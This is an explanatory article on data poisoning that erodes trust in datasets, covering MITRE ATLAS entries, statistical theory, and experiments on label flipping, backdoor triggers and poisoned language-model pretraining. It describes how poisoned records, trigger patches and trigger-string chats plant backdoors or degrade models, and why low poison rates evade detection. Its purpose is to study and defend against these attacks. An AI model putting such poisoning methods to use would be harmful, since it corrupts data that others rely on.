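# Data poisoning that erodes trust in a dataset: the damage, the cost of correction and the means of detection

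## What it means to corrupt a dataset without breaking it

Data poisoning means deliberately altering or inserting records in a dataset to harm those who use it. Some datasets are used to train machine-learning models. A model might learn to recognise animals from a million photographs, each with an attached answer, or label, such as "dog" or "fox". Others are reference datasets that people or models consult, such as an encyclopedia, a map or the index of documents that a chatbot searches before it replies. Much of the research on poisoning deals with attackers who want a model to misbehave in a particular way, but an attacker can also simply want to make the dataset worth less to its owners.

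MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, publishes a public catalogue of attacks called the *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS, 2020). Its entry *Erode Dataset Integrity* (AML.T0059), dated March 2025, is one sentence long. It describes attackers who tamper with part of a dataset to make it less useful, lower people's trust in it and make its users "waste resources correcting errors". The entry doesn't specify a method or a minimum amount of damage.

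MITRE grades the technique "Demonstrated". The next grade up, "Realized", is for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. PromptRiskDB's *Erode Dataset Integrity*, an unofficial copy of MITRE's entry, lists only one case study, a research exercise on split-view poisoning. In this kind of attack, someone changes the content behind a dataset's web links after the dataset's makers first collected it.

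### One million records, 100 of them wrong

An attacker might change 100 records in a table of one million, giving each a wrong but plausible value, such as a birth year of 1975 instead of 1957 or the label "malamute" for a husky. The poison rate, which is the share of a dataset's records that an attacker controls, would then be 0.01%.

The owner sees no sign of the corruption until somebody points it out. The file opens, all the rows and columns are there, no cell is blank and no birth year is in the future. The averages look like last month's, and a model trained on the table scores about as well as before. Anyone who relies on one of the 100 altered records gets a wrong answer, and will probably assume it is a typing mistake.

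Then the owner learns that someone has tampered with the table, perhaps from a tip or because a customer complained about one record and a colleague found two more like it. The file is the same as it was the day before, and the other 999,900 records are as correct as before. But the owner can no longer vouch for any particular record, because a plausible wrong value looks like a correct one. The owner can check records one by one, withdraw the table, keep using it with a warning, or go back to an older copy, if one exists and predates the tampering.

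The owner in this example knows that there are 100 errors. A real owner seldom knows the number, and so has no obvious point at which to stop searching.

The example shows how the three harms in MITRE's sentence differ. The dataset becomes less useful as soon as the attacker changes the records, whether or not anyone notices, and the loss depends on how many records are wrong and how much those records matter. Trust drops only when somebody notices. Most of the records that lose trust are correct, and the loss hardly depends on the number of errors, since an owner who doesn't know where the errors are is in much the same position with 100 as with 500. Correction also can't start until somebody notices, and the work grows with the size of the whole table because the owner may have to check a million records to find a hundred wrong ones.

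So an attacker who wants to cause distrust and wasted work has some reason to want the tampering discovered eventually, whereas most poisoners need it to stay hidden. The same reasoning suggests that a believable rumour of tampering could cause both harms even if no record was altered, though the ATLAS definition does not cover that case.

MITRE's related entry, *Erode AI Model Integrity*, describes the costs in more detail. An attacker feeds bad inputs to a model until its users lose confidence in it, and the organisation then pays both for attempts to fix the system and for staff to do its job by hand. The owner of a distrusted dataset could face the same two costs. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) describes a general imbalance in which attackers can often cause harm cheaply, while defenders face high costs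 for detection, verification and restoration. This is a strategist's plausible judgement, but the memorandum gives no cost figures for either side.

### Where records can change on the way

Someone collects the raw material for a dataset, people or software label it, a publisher distributes the result, and users train models on it or look things up in it. An attacker can reach the records at any of these stages.

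Collection is the most exposed stage, at least for data from the open web, because anyone who can edit a wiki or put up a web page can add material that may later be collected. Hershkovitz points out that such an attacker need not break into a protected system and may only have to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to pick it up. Private datasets avoid some of this exposure but often depend on outside firms for labels. MITRE's *Data*, the ATLAS entry on attacks through the data supply chain, notes that an attacker can alter the labels at the labelling service.

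At the distribution stage, an attacker can take a well-known open dataset, change some records and publish the altered version for others to download. MITRE's *Publish Poisoned Datasets* covers this technique. Many datasets also keep changing while people use them, and each update gives the attacker another opportunity. For example, a mail filter keeps learning from the messages its users report, and a company's document index takes in new files every day. An intruder who already has access to the owner's systems can edit the data directly.

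Because the chain is long, the person who notices an odd record is rarely the one who could say how it got there.

### Poisoning, backdoors and honest mistakes

The standard classification of poisoning attacks, from the US government's standards institute, NIST (2025), groups them by the attacker's goal. Untargeted poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, lowers a model's overall quality. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers only in a few chosen cases. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a lender's training data so that the model approves that applicant's loan.

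A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. In the first published case, which NIST dates to 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to a class they chose. The model learned to put any image with the patch into that class. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats backdoors as a special kind of targeted poisoning, which seems right, since in both the attacker wants a specific wrong answer and needs everything else to look normal.

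Backdoors have a separate entry in MITRE ATLAS, *Poison Training Data*, which covers hidden weaknesses that a trigger activates later. *Erode Dataset Integrity* requires no hidden function. It is closest to untargeted poisoning but broader, because owners can lose trust in a dataset even when the models trained on it work as well as ever.

Poisoning is hard to tell apart from honest error. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, lists the usual sources of honest error: human mistakes, ambiguous cases, faulty labelling procedures and broken sensors. The result is often a label error, meaning a record whose attached answer or category is wrong, whatever the cause. Diochnos also formally distinguishes noise from poisoning. Under noise, chance determines which records can be corrupted, and in the simplest model each label flips with the same fixed probability.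 A poisoner can make a limited number of changes and chooses which records to change. In the million-record table, noise would scatter the 100 errors at random, whereas a poisoner could put all 100 into the records of one small town.

Sabotage differs from honest error in how the wrong entries were produced, but an outsider sees only the entries. A birth year of 1975 that should be 1957 looks the same whether a tired clerk or a saboteur swapped the digits. The pattern of errors is of limited help, because honest errors can also cluster (one badly briefed labeller can get the same breed of dog wrong a thousand times) and a careful saboteur can make errors look random. The loan-applicant paper adds that labels are easy to manipulate because label errors are already common, especially in data from outside sources. In what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, the attacker controls the examples but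 not the labels, so a reviewer who looks only for mislabelled records will miss the attack.

An owner who finds 100 wrong values in a dataset can't tell from the values alone whether someone planted them. Evidence of intent has to come from outside the records, such as from an access log or an edit history.

Attempts to spoil training data are older than the current generation of AI. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, judged the poisoning of spam filters real but either impractical or easy to defeat. One method took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 pieces of spam delivered. Spammers kept trying, and Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counted at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate mail between late November 2017 and early 2018.

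### Why nothing visibly fails

According to NIST's taxonomy, untargeted poisoning is usually detectable because it sharply lowers standard performance measures such as accuracy. This appears at first to contradict the idea that poisoning can do damage that goes unnoticed.

That is true of the attacks NIST has in mind. A good example appears in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, which NIST dates to 2008. They attacked SpamBayes, a popular free mail filter, by adding spam full of ordinary dictionary words to its training mail, so the filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. When the attacker controlled about 1% of the training messages, the filter misjudged so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep it. This attack is easy to notice, and the 1% figure understates its size because the poisoned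 messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail together.

The table with 100 altered records is at the other end of the scale, and its owner doesn't notice the changes for several ordinary reasons. Software can check the form of a value but not whether it is true, so a program that requires a four-digit year accepts 1975 in place of 1957. Models are usually judged by an average over many test cases, which barely changes when a few of them go wrong. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think? (2025)* describes targeted attacks as harder to detect for this reason, since overall performance does not drop much. Owners of large datasets also expect some errors, so they correct one more wrong birth year without investigating it.

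A dataset's size also helps the attacker. The Aerospace Corporation's *Modify On-Board Values* (2022), an entry in a catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, says that poisoned examples would not be hard to slip unnoticed into training sets of thousands or millions. Hershkovitz adds that screening tools have trouble detecting poisoned records that look valid, and that audits of finished models are expensive and can miss small, well-placed distortions. Both statements are assessments rather than test results, but the 100 altered records give no reason to doubt them.

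The lack of a visible failure also makes a dataset harder to repair once the tampering is discovered. Without an event such as a crash to show when the damage began, the owner often cannot tell which of the older copies is safe to restore.

### Hashes, signatures, provenance and audits

SNIA's *data integrity*, a dictionary entry from a trade association for data storage, gives the term two meanings. In security, it means that nobody has altered or destroyed the data without authority, and in data management, it means that no accident has done so. Data can meet both definitions even if the values were wrong in the first place. For a dataset as a whole, integrity is best understood as the degree to which the data are known to be unaltered and to come from their stated source. By this definition, the million-record table loses integrity when its owner learns of the tampering, even though the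 file stays the same.

Several tools exist to establish such knowledge. A checksum is any short code used to detect changed data. A cryptographic hash is the strong kind: a program computes it from a file, it changes if any bit of the file changes, and nobody can feasibly forge it. Weaker checksums catch accidents such as a faulty disk, but a deliberate attacker can get round them. A digital signature goes a step further and proves that the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular file. (Government guidance in 2025 recommended both hashes and signatures for AI data.)

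NIST's glossary entry *Integrity authentication* describes a signature as giving assurance that data have not changed since the signature was made. Similarly, if the owner of the table computed a hash before the tampering and kept it somewhere safe, a comparison will show that the file has changed, but not which records differ or whether a colleague had good reason to change them. If the attacker altered the records earlier, during collection or labelling, the hash will match and the 100 wrong values will be part of the approved version.

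Provenance is the record of where data came from and who changed them, when and how. With good provenance, the owner might find that a single account edited 100 records on one night in March, which would answer most of the questions at once. This requires that the edits went through a system that logs them. PromptRiskDB lists two countermeasures for this technique, which are provenance and cleaning the training data.

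Cleaning a dataset requires a content audit, in which people or software examine the records to find the wrong ones. An audit can catch errors that were present before anyone computed a hash, even if no one knows who made them. But the auditor needs something to compare each value with. For a birth year, that might be a paper certificate in another building, and the auditor would have to check a million rows this way.

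## What theory says about a small share of bad records

The statistician Peter Huber introduced the standard model of bad records, called the contamination model, in 1964. A share 1 − ε of the data comes from the source the analyst cares about. The remaining share ε (the Greek letter epsilon) comes from another source, about which the analyst assumes nothing. It might be a broken sensor, a careless clerk or a saboteur. If the other source is an attacker, ε is the poison rate. In the table with 100 wrong values among a million records, ε is 0.0001.

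### Means and medians

Suppose the true values in a table average 50 and an attacker replaces 1% of them, picked at random, with 1,000. The mean becomes 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 59.5. If ε is the share of values replaced, the mean shifts by ε times the difference between the average bad value and the true mean, here 0.01 × 950 = 9.5. The formula puts no limit on the bad values, and replacing the same 1% with a million would raise the mean above 10,000. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, concludes that contamination can bias a mean without limit, however small ε is.

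A range check limits how far an attacker can move the mean. If software cuts every value above 100 down to 100, the same attack gives a mean of 0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × 100 = 50.5, and the attacker can't push it any higher without controlling more records. The effect is even smaller in the million-record table, where changing the birth year from 1957 to 1975 in a hundred records moves the average by 0.0018 years, or about 16 hours.

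The median, the middle value once all the values are in order, moves less because it depends on how many values lie on each side of it, not on how far away they lie. If planted values make up 1% of the table and all sit at the top, the new median falls at roughly the 50.5th percentile of the true values. If the true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the median rises from 50 to about 50.13, whether the planted values are 1,000 or a billion.

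Statisticians summarise this contrast with the breakdown point. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, define it as the smallest share of values in a given dataset that must be replaced to move an estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing one value is enough to do this to the mean, so its breakdown point is effectively zero. The median's breakdown point is one half, the highest possible for any estimate of a typical value that rises by a given amount when every value rises by that amount.

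A high breakdown point prevents extreme errors but still allows smaller ones. If 40% of the values in the bell-curve example were planted at the top, the median would not have broken down, but it would be near 60, which is badly wrong.

An ordinary value can also cause breakdown. Davies and Gather give a set of 11 numbers between 1.0 and 1.9, five of them equal to 1.3. A common robust measure of spread is the median of the numbers' distances from their own median, which here is 0.2. Changing the single 1.0 to 1.3 reduces the measure to zero, as if the numbers didn't vary at all. By convention that counts as breakdown, and no range check would catch it, since 1.3 is already the most common value in the set.

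### The limit on what a learner can guarantee

Classification is harder to analyse than averaging, but here too there is a firm limit. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li consider a program that learns from labelled examples received one at a time. Each example is genuine with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise, an adversary chooses both the example and its label. The adversary knows the correct rule, how common each kind of example is and the program's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. The program must still find, with high probability, a rule whose error is below a target e.

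Kearns and Li prove that no program can guarantee an error below e once ε, the share of bad data, reaches e/(1 + e). (Their paper uses ε for the desired error instead.) To guarantee an error below 10%, the bad share must stay below one eleventh, or about 9.1%.

The proof constructs two worlds that the program cannot tell apart. Suppose the program sorts photographs into dogs and foxes, and there are two rare, unfamiliar kinds of animal, U and W. In the first world, U is a dog and W is a fox. Of 100 honest photographs labelled "dog", 90 show labradors and 10 show U, and the adversary adds 10 of W with the same label. In the second world, W is a dog and U is a fox. The honest photographs labelled "dog" show 90 labradors and 10 of W, and the adversary adds 10 of U. Either way, the program receives 90 photographs of labradors, 10 of U and 10 of W, all labelled "dog". The adversary does the same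 with the photographs labelled "fox".

The program can now only guess which world it is in, and a wrong guess misplaces 10% of the dogs. The adversary supplied 10 of the 110 photographs, or one eleventh. Collecting more photographs doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same in both worlds. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, learning gets harder even before the bad share reaches the limit. The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the remaining gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed.

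Some of the assumptions are strict. The guarantee has to hold for every possible rule and every mix of examples, including an unlucky mix in which two unfamiliar kinds appear at just the frequencies that make the attack work. This attack would fail against a program with outside knowledge, such as a zoology handbook that settles what U is.

The limit can also be too high, because it ignores computing time and assumes that the program sees both dogs and foxes. Kearns and Li show that a program given only positive examples can tolerate far fewer bad records. If it has to find which of 101 yes-or-no features all positive examples have in common, with an error below 10%, the tolerable share of bad records falls from 9.1% to less than 0.1%.

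Rearranged, the bound implies that a malicious share ε can force an error of about ε/(1 − ε), which is nearly ε when the share is small. For the million-record table, that is about 0.01%. This figure is reassuring only about overall error. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) points out that the classic theory, including Kearns and Li's, covers only untargeted poisoning, not attacks on chosen cases. If all 100 bad records belong to a town of 400 people, the overall error rate is still 0.01%, but a quarter of the town's records are wrong.

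Random errors do much less harm than chosen ones. If 30% of all labels are flipped at random, about 70% of the labels on any one kind of animal are still right, so with enough photographs the majority gives the correct answer for labradors, for U and for W. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes the general result that many efficient learning methods can reach any desired accuracy under random label noise, as long as the noise rate stays clearly below one half. Most random errors fall on common cases, where honest examples outnumber them. The adversary in the dog and fox example plants photographs only of a rare kind, one for each honest example of that kind.

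### How fast the damage grows

The worst-case bound does not describe how quickly an ordinary model gets worse as the poison rate rises from zero. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study this through the rule

damage ≈ C × ε^a

where damage is the extra error on clean data, C is a constant and a is the exponent they want to explain. They took up the question because language models they had trained on partly corrupted text followed such a rule with an exponent that wasn't a whole number.

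The exponent a matters most at low poison rates. Cutting the poison rate ε by a factor of 100 cuts the damage by a factor of 10,000 if a is 2, 100 if a is 1, and 10 if a is one half.

**Smooth problems.** Training adjusts the numbers in a model, called parameters, to reach the lowest point of the loss. The loss is a surface that gives the model's error for every setting of the parameters. In the simplest case there is one parameter, θ. Suppose the clean data contribute a loss of (θ − 50)² and the poisoned data (θ − 100)², weighted by their shares, 1 − ε and ε. The combined loss is lowest at θ = 50 + 50ε. At a poison rate of 1% this is 50.5, the same as the capped mean above.

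The extra loss on clean data is (50ε)², where ε is the poison rate, so it is 0.25 at a rate of 1% and 1 at a rate of 2%. Doubling the rate quadruples the extra loss because the parameter moves in proportion to ε, and the loss rises with the square of how far the parameter is from the point of lowest loss.

Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any number of parameters under three conditions. The losses must be analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness, the training loss must curve upwards in every direction around its minimum, and the clean test loss must be lowest where the clean training loss is. The increase in test loss then contains only whole-number powers of ε, and the first power drops out because the test loss is flat at its minimum. If training stops before the model reaches the minimum, the first power returns, but that is still a whole number. An exponent such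 as 1.4 is therefore a sign that something in the problem isn't smooth.

Their proposed cause is heavy-tailed data, in which very large values are rare but carry a good part of the information. In their model, the chance that a value exceeds t is t^(−q), with q greater than 1. When q is 2, one value in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. The learner caps each record's influence at a level τ (tau), much as the range check capped values at 100. The attacker knows the cap and plants records that stay under it.

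Raising the cap τ gives each poisoned record more influence but discards less information from honest records. With plentiful data, the error from lost information shrinks like τ^(−(q − 1)), the error from poisoned records grows like ετ, where ε is the poison rate, and the damage is the square of their sum. If q = 2 and the constants are 1, the sum is 1/τ + ετ. At a poison rate of 1%, the best cap is 10, the sum is 0.2 and the damage is 0.04. At a rate of 0.01%, the best cap is 100, the sum is 0.02 and the damage is 0.0004.

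When the poison rate fell a hundredfold, so did the damage, which makes the exponent 1 instead of 2. The general formula for the exponent is 2 − 2/q, which approaches 2 when extreme values are very rare (a large q). The argument from smoothness fails because the best cap depends on the poison rate and grows without limit as the rate approaches zero, so there is no fixed minimum to take a small step away from. Capping alone doesn't lower the exponent.

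**Scarce data.** The last calculation assumed many records for every parameter. In the model each record affects exactly one parameter, which makes it easy to see what happens otherwise. Take a poison rate of 1% and a cap of 10, and ignore constants again:

- If each parameter has thousands of records, about 1% of them are bad everywhere. Each parameter shifts by about 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, and the squared error is 0.01.
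- If each parameter has only a record or so, about 99 parameters in 100 have no poison at all. The hundredth has a bad record with little to outweigh it and shifts by about 10. Its squared error is 100, which averages out to 1 over all the parameters.

The same poison rate does a hundred times as much damage when data are scarce. The poison then contributes ετ² to the damage instead of ε²τ², and the damage from lost information becomes τ^(−q). The best balance between the two gives an exponent of q/(q + 2), which is one half when q = 2.

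The exponent for very small poison rates depends on the order in which two limits are taken. In one, the poison rate ε shrinks towards zero, and in the other, the number of records per parameter grows towards infinity. If the data grow first, every parameter ends up with many poisoned records, however small ε is, and the clean records dilute them. If ε shrinks first, poisoned records become isolated and affect parameters that have few clean records to offset them. At q = 2, the exponent is 1 in the first case and one half in the second. Halder and colleagues checked this in simulations, where the fitted exponent fell from 1.0 to 0.5 as they raised the number of parameters relative to records.

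A real dataset has a fixed size and a fixed poison rate, so the damage depends on which effect dominates. Halder and colleagues expect the plentiful-data rule to hold only while the poison rate is at least about as large as the ratio of effective parameters to effective records, both of which are hard to measure. Below that, the exponent changes, so a curve fitted at poison rates of several per cent may be a poor guide to a rate of 0.01%. For most values of q (those above about 1.24), the curve would also underestimate the damage, which falls more slowly than predicted as the poison rate drops. This matters because an attacker who wants to go unnoticed has good reason to keep the rate low.

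The exact results hold only for this stylised model. Nobody sets a cap τ when training a language model, but Halder and colleagues argue that limited training time has the same effect, because a model trained for longer learns more of the rare honest signal and also more of the poison. They present this as a plausible mechanism that rests on several untested assumptions. The theory also doesn't give the value of the constant C for any particular dataset, so the owner of the million-record table could not use it to predict how much worse a model would get.

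### What a few unknown errors do to trust

If a dataset's owner knows that 100 of its million records are bad but not which ones, each record is 99.99% likely to be sound. Someone who looks up a single birth year has little reason to distrust it.

The more records a result combines, the more likely it is to include a bad one. If one record in 10,000 is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen records are all sound is 0.9999ⁿ. The chance of including at least one bad record is therefore about 1% for a result that draws on 100 records, 10% for 1,000, 63% for 10,000 and over 99% for 50,000. A sample of 10,000 contains one bad record on average, but the chance is below 100% because some samples contain two or three and others none. The same formula determines how many records an auditor must sample to have a given chance of finding a bad one.

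Using a bad record does not always make a result wrong. One birth year that is off by 18 years shifts an average over 10,000 people by less than a day. But a list of everyone born before 1960 will miss a person whose year was changed from 1957 to 1975, and one bad record can change which resident appears to be the oldest. Users have the most reason to lose trust when they combine many records in a way that lets a single error spoil the result.

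The calculation assumes that bad records are no more likely than others to be used in a result, but an attacker can corrupt the records that people consult most. In the town of 400 people with 100 bad records, a result that draws on just ten residents has about a 95% chance of including at least one bad record. Owners also seldom know how many errors their data contains. If there were 10,000 instead of 100, a result based on 100 records would have a 63% chance of including at least one, up from 1%.

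If a dataset is known to contain one bad record in 10,000, looking something up in it is still worthwhile on average as long as the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 10,000 times the benefit of a right one. This condition is easy to meet for a quiz but could be hard to meet for a drug dose.

### Akerlof's lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of what happens when buyers can't tell good items from bad. Its example is used cars. Sellers know whether their car is good or a "lemon", but buyers don't, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price, which reflects average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more of the better cars leave the market.

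In Akerlof's worked example, no cars are sold. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. But at any price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. Those cars have an average quality of p/2, so they are worth an average of three quarters of p to a buyer, and nobody buys. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade it drives out as well as the money that cheated buyers lose.

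The first step of the argument applies well to a tampered dataset. A user who can't tell the 999,900 correct records from the 100 wrong ones has to discount them all equally. Akerlof gives an example that resembles data poisoning. Rice sellers in Indian bazaars deliberately added stones of the same colour and shape as the grains, so housewives had to check all the rice to remove a small amount of stone.

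The rest of Akerlof's argument fits a poisoned dataset less well. In his argument, a market unravels because sellers know which items are good and hold them back. The owner of a poisoned table doesn't know which records are good, and correct records don't leave the table when its reputation falls. Only the saboteur knows which records are bad, and the saboteur isn't selling anything. Akerlof also works out the case in which buyers and sellers are equally ignorant, where trade continues at a price that reflects average quality. For a table with a known error rate of 0.01%, that would mean a very small discount. Many datasets are free, however, so users who lose confidence can't respond by paying less. They can only check the data themselves or stop using it.

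The full argument fits competition between publishers better. A publisher that pays for careful checking knows more about the quality of its data than its customers do. If customers can't tell which data have been carefully checked, they won't pay extra for them, and careful publishers have less reason to stay in business or to keep checking. A few notorious cases of tampering could then hurt publishers whose data are clean.

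Akerlof lists institutions that counter this problem, including guarantees, which move the risk to the seller, and brand names, which let disappointed customers punish a seller by not buying again. A dataset publisher could offer either, but both depend on customers discovering defects. A car buyer usually does so within months, while someone using a birth year that is plausible but wrong may never notice the error.

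## Training experiments that measure loss of overall quality

The theory gives limits and growth rates but not the loss for any real model. To measure that loss, researchers train two models with the same design and training schedule, one on clean data and the other on data in which they have corrupted a known share. They then test both models on the same clean data, which neither saw in training, and measure the damage as the gap between the two scores. The test data have to be clean because a model that has learned the planted errors would otherwise get credit for repeating them.

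Part of that gap may come from the poisoned model training on fewer clean records. If both models train on the same total amount of data, the bad records replace clean ones, so the poisoned model would do slightly worse even if it learned nothing from the bad records.

### Flipped labels

The simplest untargeted attack changes only the labels of the training examples. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tried this on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), two standard collections of small grey images with ten categories each. They took 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images from each collection, then replaced the labels of a randomly chosen 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images with random wrong ones.

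They trained three kinds of classifier. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) both multiply each pixel by a learned weight and add up the results. The random forest takes a vote among 100 decision trees. The table gives the percentage of clean test images that each classified correctly.

| Images and classifier | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
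| Digits, logistic regression | 90.05 | 87.65 | 85.90 | 83.00 |
| Digits, linear SVM | 84.00 | 81.25 | 80.45 | 79.05 |
| Digits, random forest | 94.75 | 94.20 | 94.40 | 94.00 |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 82.95 | 81.05 | 79.75 | 77.95 |
| Clothing, linear SVM | 76.65 | 71.50 | 70.05 | 70.65 |
| Clothing, random forest | 84.55 | 83.85 | 83.95 | 84.35 |

Logistic regression on digits lost the most, about seven percentage points with 20% of the labels wrong. The random forest never lost more than 0.75 points, or 15 test images, and on clothing it did better with 20% of labels flipped than with 5%. Differences that small are probably due to chance, especially since all the results come from a single random seed.

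As the theory of random errors predicts, a method that roughly follows the majority label among similar images can still classify an image correctly when some labels are wrong. A random forest comes close to doing this, because different trees learn different wrong labels and the vote cancels most of them out. A linear model has only one set of weights for each category, and every wrong label affects those weights.

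Khan and Abusaqer describe the flips as an attack, but the labels to change were chosen at random, so in Diochnos's terms this is noise. The figures are closer to the minimum damage a deliberate attack could do than to the maximum.

### Why a chosen output usually takes less poison

In the same experiments, Khan and Abusaqer tested a backdoor by putting a small white square in the corner of some training images and labelling those images as category 0. With 5% of the images poisoned, the classifiers put between 96.7% and 100% of test images with the square into category 0. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. For the random forest on digits, flipping 5% of the labels had lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point, while the same share of backdoor images let the attacker make the model put every image with the square into category 0.

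The likely reason is that poisoned data has to compete with clean data. To make a classifier worse at recognising shirts in general, the wrong labels have to outweigh several hundred correct ones. But clean images almost never have a white square in that corner, so nearly all the images with a square are poisoned, and these all have the same label. A trigger is an extreme case of the rare animals in Kearns and Li's proof, with almost no correctly labelled examples to outweigh. Halder and colleagues likewise used larger poison rates than researchers who study backdoors, because they wanted to lower a model's overall quality.

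Simple attacks tend to follow this pattern, but carefully made poison can break it. Many neural networks consist of units that output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for every example stops learning, because training has no signal with which to adjust it. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, designed synthetic images to push a network towards this state. They added 200 of these images, all labelled as the same digit, to the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a poison rate of about 0.33%. Accuracy on clean digits fell from about 96% to between 86% and 88% in most of their tests. None of Khan and Abusaqer's classifiers lost that much accuracy with 20% of labels flipped.

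The result comes from one small network, with one run per condition and only five passes through the data. The attacker must also know the model's design and have access to its training data. The effect was erratic. Poison labelled "9" did no lasting harm, and when Li and colleagues used ten times as many images, spread over all ten labels, accuracy dropped at first but recovered almost completely. A model that stopped recognising a single digit would also lose about nine or ten points, so overall accuracy alone cannot show whether the decline was general.

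### Language models trained on gibberish and French

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual measure of its overall quality is perplexity, or how badly it predicts text it has not seen before. A perplexity of 36 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick from 36 equally likely tokens. The loss that training reduces is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a rise of 0.01 in the loss is a rise of about 1% in perplexity.

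Halder and colleagues developed their theory from training runs of five models patterned on OLMo, an open family of language models. The five ranged from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. The team trained each from scratch on C4, a public collection of web text, using 8.7 billion tokens for the smallest and 39.9 billion for the largest.

The experiments used two kinds of poison, both made up of short chats in which the user's message contained one unusual character repeated ten times. In the gibberish version the reply was random characters, and in the language-switching version it was a French translation of the opening of an English document. A script scattered these chats through the clean text until they reached a set number of tokens. No clean text was removed, so adding poison equal to 10% of the clean tokens made it 9.1% of the total.

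Halder and colleagues compared each poisoned model with its clean twin at matching points in training and recorded the percentage by which the poisoned model's perplexity on clean text was higher. This gap grew with the poison rate ε for both kinds of poison, roughly following the rule damage ≈ C × ε^a, which their theory is meant to explain.

The exponent a reportedly changed during training. It started near 1, which means that damage was proportional to the poison rate. In the smaller models it then fell towards 0, where damage would hardly depend on the rate. In the larger models it rose above 1, so halving the poison more than halved the damage. The proposed explanation is a mismatch between training and test data that matters more for small models. A figure for the damage at 5% poison therefore means little without the model's size and stage of training.

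At the end of the planned training, larger models had a higher exponent a and a higher constant C. Whether larger models are more easily damaged than smaller ones therefore depends on the poison rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has C = 1 and a = 1 while a large one has C = 2 and a = 1.2. At a poison rate of 10%, perplexity rises by 10% in the small model and 12.6% in the large one. At a rate of 1%, it rises by 1% in the small model and 0.8% in the large one.

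Differences in training length also complicate the comparison between model sizes. Halder and colleagues give a formula for how many tokens each model should train on. It yields about 20 billion for the largest model, but they report training that model on almost exactly twice as many. Since sensitivity also changes with training time, the largest model's result mixes the effect of size with that of longer training.

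Every poisoned record in the experiment contained the same odd string of characters, so a model could learn to produce gibberish or French only after that string and still treat ordinary text as before. The experiment measured the side effects of that kind of poison on clean text. Bad text without a marker would be harder for a model to separate from ordinary text, and might do more harm per token.

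### A worked example with random noise

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, ran a similar experiment with random noise and published the constants of their fitted curve, so it is possible to work out a loss at a stated poison rate. They trained a small language model on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of C4. At each size they corrupted between none and half of the text samples, replacing half the tokens in each corrupted sample with random ones. With three runs for each combination, that came to 63 runs. The fitted curve is

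loss = 3.439 + 1,441.5 / (D^0.396 × Q^0.401)

where D is the number of training tokens and Q is the share of samples left intact.

With 10 billion clean tokens, the second term is about 0.159 and the loss is 3.598, a perplexity of 36.5. If 10% of the samples are corrupt, Q is 0.9, the second term rises to about 0.165, and perplexity rises by 0.7% to about 36.8. Only half the tokens in each corrupted sample are wrong, so a poison rate of 10% by sample is 5% by token. With half of all samples corrupted, perplexity rises by only about 5%.

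A given share of corrupted samples does more damage when data are scarce. Corrupting 10% of the samples raises perplexity by 4.3% when training on 100 million tokens, about six times the increase when training on 10 billion.

In Subramanyam and colleagues' formula for language modelling, the exponent on the number of tokens D is almost the same size as the exponent on quality Q, so the loss with 10% of samples corrupted equals the loss from a clean dataset about 10% smaller. The corrupted samples were worth roughly nothing to the model, even though half their tokens were genuine, but they did no harm beyond taking the place of good text. This suggests that language models are less robust to moderate corruption than the researchers conclude. They base their conclusion on the exponent on Q being well below 1, which means that the effective amount of data shrinks more slowly than its quality.

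Corruption did slightly less damage in the team's second task, translation from English to German. The team blanked out half the tokens in each corrupted sample instead of replacing them with wrong ones, and by the same calculation, corrupting 10% of the samples was like losing 7% of the data.

The lowest noise level tested was 10% of samples, so applying the formula below that is extrapolation. The formula also always makes damage proportional to the corrupted share when that share is small, whatever the data look like, so it can't be used to test whether Halder and colleagues are right about fractional exponents.

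### When noise does little harm

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) found the mildest effect, in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*. They trained models with the design and size of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on about 8 billion tokens of web text, to which they added random tokens to simulate the garbled pages that web crawlers collect. When 5% of the data was noise, the loss on clean text rose by 0.2%. At 20%, it rose by about 1%.

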